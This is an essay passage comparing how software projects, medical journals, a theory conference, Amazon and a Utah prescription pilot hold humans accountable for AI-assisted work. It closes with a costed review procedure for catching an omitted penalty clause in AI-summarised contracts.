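Thousands of programmers contribute to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Each change carries a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name. By adding this line, the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, as set out in the Developer Certificate of Origin.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* documentation says that AI agents must not add the Signed-off-by line to a contribution and that "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the code must review everything that AI generated and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The project's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds, "You are expected to understand and to be able to defend everything you submit."

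The certificate covers only the right to submit the code, so someone could honestly certify code that crashes. The duty to review comes from the other guidance. A signature box on a contract is just as ambiguous, and a company could fix that by stating beside the box what the signer is certifying.

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, is one of two other software projects with similar policies. It requires authors to "self-review and understand" all their changes, with or without AI. Two committers (contributors who can approve code) must review each change, and an author who is a committer counts as one of them. Committers who submit changes they don't understand may lose that status. If a reviewer comments on an AI agent's work, the agent's operator must answer personally, because "a human reply must get a human reply".

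Chromium also asks authors to flag AI-assisted parts that they are unsure about. This is more useful than a general AI label because it directs the reviewer to likely problems, but it misses problems the author doesn't suspect. The terms analyst, for example, would have flagged nothing because he found his summary clear.

Webpack's *AI Usage Policy*, which covers a widely used tool for packaging website code, is blunter: "The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable for their contributions." It requires contributors to read AI output before asking anyone else to review it. The policy calls unreviewed output an "extractive contribution" because volunteers have to do the work of reviewing it. One Linux reviewer gave up memory-management duties because of the time lost to poor AI patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management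 duties*.

All three projects place the consequences on the person who submitted the work and could have checked it first. Kernel maintainers, who decide what goes into each part of Linux, can also refuse or postpone a change. The procurement manager could hardly do either with thirty contracts a week.

Even an expert approver benefits from a second reviewer. In October 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, submitted ten patches made with Claude Code. The agent wrote the code and tests, and he ran the benchmarks. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in a certain order.

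### The label that Linux dropped

Until recently, Linux contributors also had to add an "Assisted-by" tag to AI-assisted changes. The tag originally identified the tool and the model version. In July, Brauner (2026) proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that the model's name gave its maker free advertising and gave reviewers little useful information. The September version of the rules used the shorter form.

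Another developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to drop the tag because many people didn't use it and nobody was sure what it was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that they should get people to follow the rule. Corbet (2026) thought that many contributors didn't know about it.

By October Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in a forthcoming version of Linux carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Maintainers agreed on 8 October to drop the tag, and the current rules no longer include it.

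A reviewer learns very little from a missing tag when few people use tags. Suppose half of the changes involved AI and every tag was accurate. Of every 100 changes, 10 would be tagged, and 40 of the 90 untagged changes would still involve AI. A reviewer who saw no tag could lower her estimate of the chance that AI was involved only from 50% to 44%.

The tag was also vague when people did use it. One participant in the July discussion asked how much AI help required the tag, since AI assistance could mean code from a single prompt or code that a person had carefully reviewed.

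Although the project dropped the tag, its other guidelines still asked contributors to disclose their use of AI, as Pinchart (2026) pointed out in July. Those guidelines list useful details to include, such as the prompts, the parts affected and the tests. Another maintainer used this information to decide how and how soon to review a patch, but didn't need a tag for that. Maintainers suggested putting the disclosure in the cover letter, which introduces a set of changes, instead of the permanent description stored with the code, according to a report quoted in LPAR's critical blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026).

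This suits the approver, who reads the cover letter when she decides, but it is less helpful to someone investigating a fault two years later. LPAR objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI introduced a defect, though an investigator could still search the mailing-list archives. The packaging company would want both a note the manager sees before she signs and a record the finance director can find afterwards.

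Disclosing AI use also puts honest contributors at a disadvantage. The kernel guidelines allow maintainers to give AI-generated work extra scrutiny, give it lower priority than human work, or reject it. That is reasonable for a maintainer with limited time, but contributors can avoid this treatment by not disclosing. Office workers already have a reason to keep quiet about using AI, because disclosing it lowers colleagues' trust. A company could reduce the penalty by asking everyone how they checked their work, whether or not they used AI. Unlike a missing AI label, a blank answer would be noticeable.

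### Authors who can answer

Long before chatbots, medical journals sometimes listed prominent doctors as authors on papers they had barely worked on. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose *Recommendations* many journals follow, therefore links authorship to accountability. An author must have contributed substantially to the research, helped to write or revise the paper, and approved the final version. The author must also agree to be accountable for the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates questions about any part of it.

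In 2023 the committee added that chatbots should not be authors because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". Authors who use AI have to describe how they used it in both the cover letter and the paper.

The rule followed a few cases like the one Stokel-Walker (2023) reported in Nature's *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*, in which *Nurse Education in Practice* credited ChatGPT as co-author of an editorial. The journal's editor said that the credit was a mistake and that the journal would correct it. But removing ChatGPT from a list of authors also removes the most visible sign that AI helped, so readers know less unless the authors disclose it elsewhere.

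Authors seldom disclose AI use. In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, He and Bu (2025) found that 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed it. Many of the others may not have used AI, but surely more than a few did.

The ICMJE's rules deal better with specialised work. A surgeon need not redo the statistician's calculations, but she should know which co-author is responsible for them. The procurement manager could have met that standard, since she knew who was responsible for the contract's terms, but she still would not have known that he had relied on an AI summary.

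### Explaining the work on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a more direct test of whether authors understand their work. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each submission must come with a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

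A video gives reviewers some evidence that at least one author understands the paper, although an author can rehearse a script that AI wrote. Reviewers would learn more by asking questions, as they can under the Chromium and webpack policies, because the author can't prepare every answer. Whether the paper is correct is a separate question, because an author may clearly explain a flawed proof, and a computer can now check some long proofs that no author could explain.

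The videos also take time to watch. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 at the previous two editions. If each video lasted ten minutes, watching them all would take about 278 hours. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the rule, so the increase does not show that it has failed.

The terms analyst could have explained his one-page summary fluently without exposing the problem with the packaging contract. If asked what would happen after a drop in orders, he might well have answered "nothing", because the summary mentioned no penalty. The question helps only if he has to show where in the contract he found the answer.

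### A senior engineer's approval

In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases. On 10 March the company held a meeting about several recent outages. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that internal documents obtained by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents", some involving AI coding tools. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that, according to a briefing note for the meeting, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes the note as describing the incidents as having a "high blast radius", meaning that they affected many systems.

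Amazon played down the role of AI, calling the review "part of normal business" and attributing the six-hour failure to an erroneous software deployment. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon also said only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that the cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that Amazon described two earlier outages at its cloud business, in December 2025, as "extremely limited".

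If Amazon's account is right, senior sign-off might not have prevented that incident. A senior engineer can read the proposed change but may not see the information that led a colleague to make it. If an AI tool had only given advice, the junior engineer might not have thought of the change as AI-assisted.

The rule brings in someone with more skill, who presumably has the power to refuse, but it doesn't set aside time for the reviews. Suppose a senior engineer covers five juniors who each make four AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper review takes twenty minutes. The reviews would take six hours and forty minutes of the senior engineer's day. PC Gamer notes that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025, so there may be fewer people to share this work. The rule also gives junior engineers a reason not to mention that they used AI, because changes made without AI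 can avoid the extra approval.

In the packaging case, a second signature would have achieved very little, because the head of procurement would have read the same two-page memo and the contract would still have contained the undisclosed penalty.

### Review that loosens with experience

A pilot in Utah starts with close supervision and relaxes it in stages. Since 5 October 2026, Utah has allowed the company Nolla Health to use an AI system to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the AI's decisions afterward, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

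This reserves expert time for the period when people know least about the system. The reviewer also knows exactly which decisions AI made, unlike the procurement manager. But the first hundred patients provide fairly weak evidence about rare errors. If each patient gets one prescription and one in 200 contains a serious error, the chance that the first hundred contain none is 0.995^100, or about 61%. For the first 500, it is about 8%. Both figures assume that the physician would recognise every error, but people who approve a long series of harmless requests tend to become less alert.

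Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the damage from a mistake and makes this gradual approach easier to defend. The approach would suit contracts less well, because a tool that had correctly summarised a hundred ordinary supply contracts might still fail on one with unusual terms.

After the pilot's first hundred patients, the physician can correct a prescription but can no longer stop it from being issued. Once only a sample is checked, the physician cannot fairly answer for prescriptions outside it. Whoever decided that the system's record justified less review should answer for those.

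### What evidence there is

There appears to be no public data on whether any of the five practices reduces errors. The available figures for Linux's tag and the journals' disclosure rules measure how often people disclosed AI use. The rest of the case for these practices, including the assessments in this table, is based on judgement.

| Practice | Can find out what AI produced | Time and skill | Power to refuse | Who faces consequences | Outcome data |
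|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off for software | If the contributor discloses it | Contributor must understand; reviewers' time still scarce | Yes | Mainly the contributor | Disclosure rates only |
| Medical authorship rules | If the authors disclose it | Each author must contribute; time not covered | Authors approve the final version | The authors | Disclosure rates only |
| STOC's videos | Not from the video alone | One author shows understanding | Reviewers can reject | The named authors | None; too new |
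| Amazon's senior sign-off | Partly | More skill, but more work too | Presumably | Not reported | None published |
| Utah's staged review | Yes | A physician reviews, with less work over time | Before issue for the first 100 patients only | Not reported | None; too new |

The closest experimental support for asking people how they checked their work still comes from flight simulations with students who expected to justify their accuracy.

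Companies could get better evidence cheaply by testing each procedure with planted errors. Amazon could also compare outages before and after its rule, but the result would be hard to interpret if the company changed other safeguards at the same time.

### One name for each stage

A company could divide responsibility by stage instead of making one person answer for everything. It would record who set the task, who checked the facts and who accepted the risk. In the packaging case, the terms analyst could answer for checking the contract, and the manager for deciding that its risks were worth taking.

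Linux already works somewhat like this. When Brauner proposed shortening the AI tag, he signed off on the patch, three other people added their names as reviewers, and Corbet added his sign-off below theirs. Anyone can see who did what, even for a change that added only two lines and removed six.

The advantage of dividing responsibility this way is that each person answers for something they were in a position to know. One objection is that it recreates the problem of many hands. If the penalty clause gets through, the person who set the task can blame the checker, the checker can say nobody asked about penalties, and the manager can say she accepted only the risks on the list. The lawyers in the *Lacey* case had divided their work informally in this way, and none of them checked the citations.

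This objection is strongest when the stages are vague. The *Lacey* lawyers had no record of who would check what, so a written assignment before they started would probably have exposed the gap. But a badly worded assignment could also leave a gap. The AI summary contained no false statements but left something out, so an analyst told to "check the facts" could confirm everything in it and miss the omission. His assignment would have to include finding out what the summary had left out.

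Someone also has to answer for how responsibility is divided. The manager could refuse to sign until each stage had a named person and an answer, and her superior would answer for giving people enough time to do this. One person would still sign off at the end, but she would be certifying something she could check.

### Catching the penalty clause

The company could combine the better parts of these practices into a procedure for its larger contracts:

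1. The terms analyst reads the whole contract and answers a fixed list of questions. One is "What do we owe if we order less than expected?" Each answer has to cite a clause, and "nothing" means that he looked and found no such clause.
2. A second AI tool answers the same questions from the contract, without access to the first tool's summary or the analyst's answers.
3. The manager receives both sets of answers, marked with who or what produced them. She reads the clauses they cite and resolves any disagreement before she signs.
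4. The finance director picks one contract in ten, whatever its outcome, and asks how the analyst and the manager checked it.

The fixed questions matter most, because an unanswered question leaves a visible gap on the page.

Suppose the analyst would notice the clause 80% of the time and the second tool 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would miss it in 2% of cases. If they tended to miss the same clauses, perhaps because of obscure wording, that could rise to as much as 10%. Either way, the manager would probably have learned about the penalty before signing.

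The procedure could cost £24,000 a year in staff time. If six of the manager's thirty weekly contracts were large enough to qualify, and each took an hour and a half to read, the analyst would spend nine hours a week on them. The manager would spend another two hours, at twenty minutes per contract. Three fifteen-minute conversations between the manager and the finance director would add an hour and a half of their combined time, and the analyst could answer by e-mail. The total would be 12.5 hours a week, or 600 hours over a 48-week year, costed at £40 an hour.

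For that money, the company would check 288 large contracts a year. If one in fifty contained an expensive clause that would otherwise be missed, there would be nearly six such clauses, and the procedure would catch at least five in an average year. It would pay for itself if each clause caught saved the company more than about £4,600. But AI would no longer save the analyst much time on these contracts, and some deals would take longer to sign.

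The other twenty-four contracts each week would still be approved from a summary alone. That may be sensible for small orders, but someone has to set the order value below which nobody reads the full contract. If one of those contracts contains an expensive penalty, that person should have to explain the choice.
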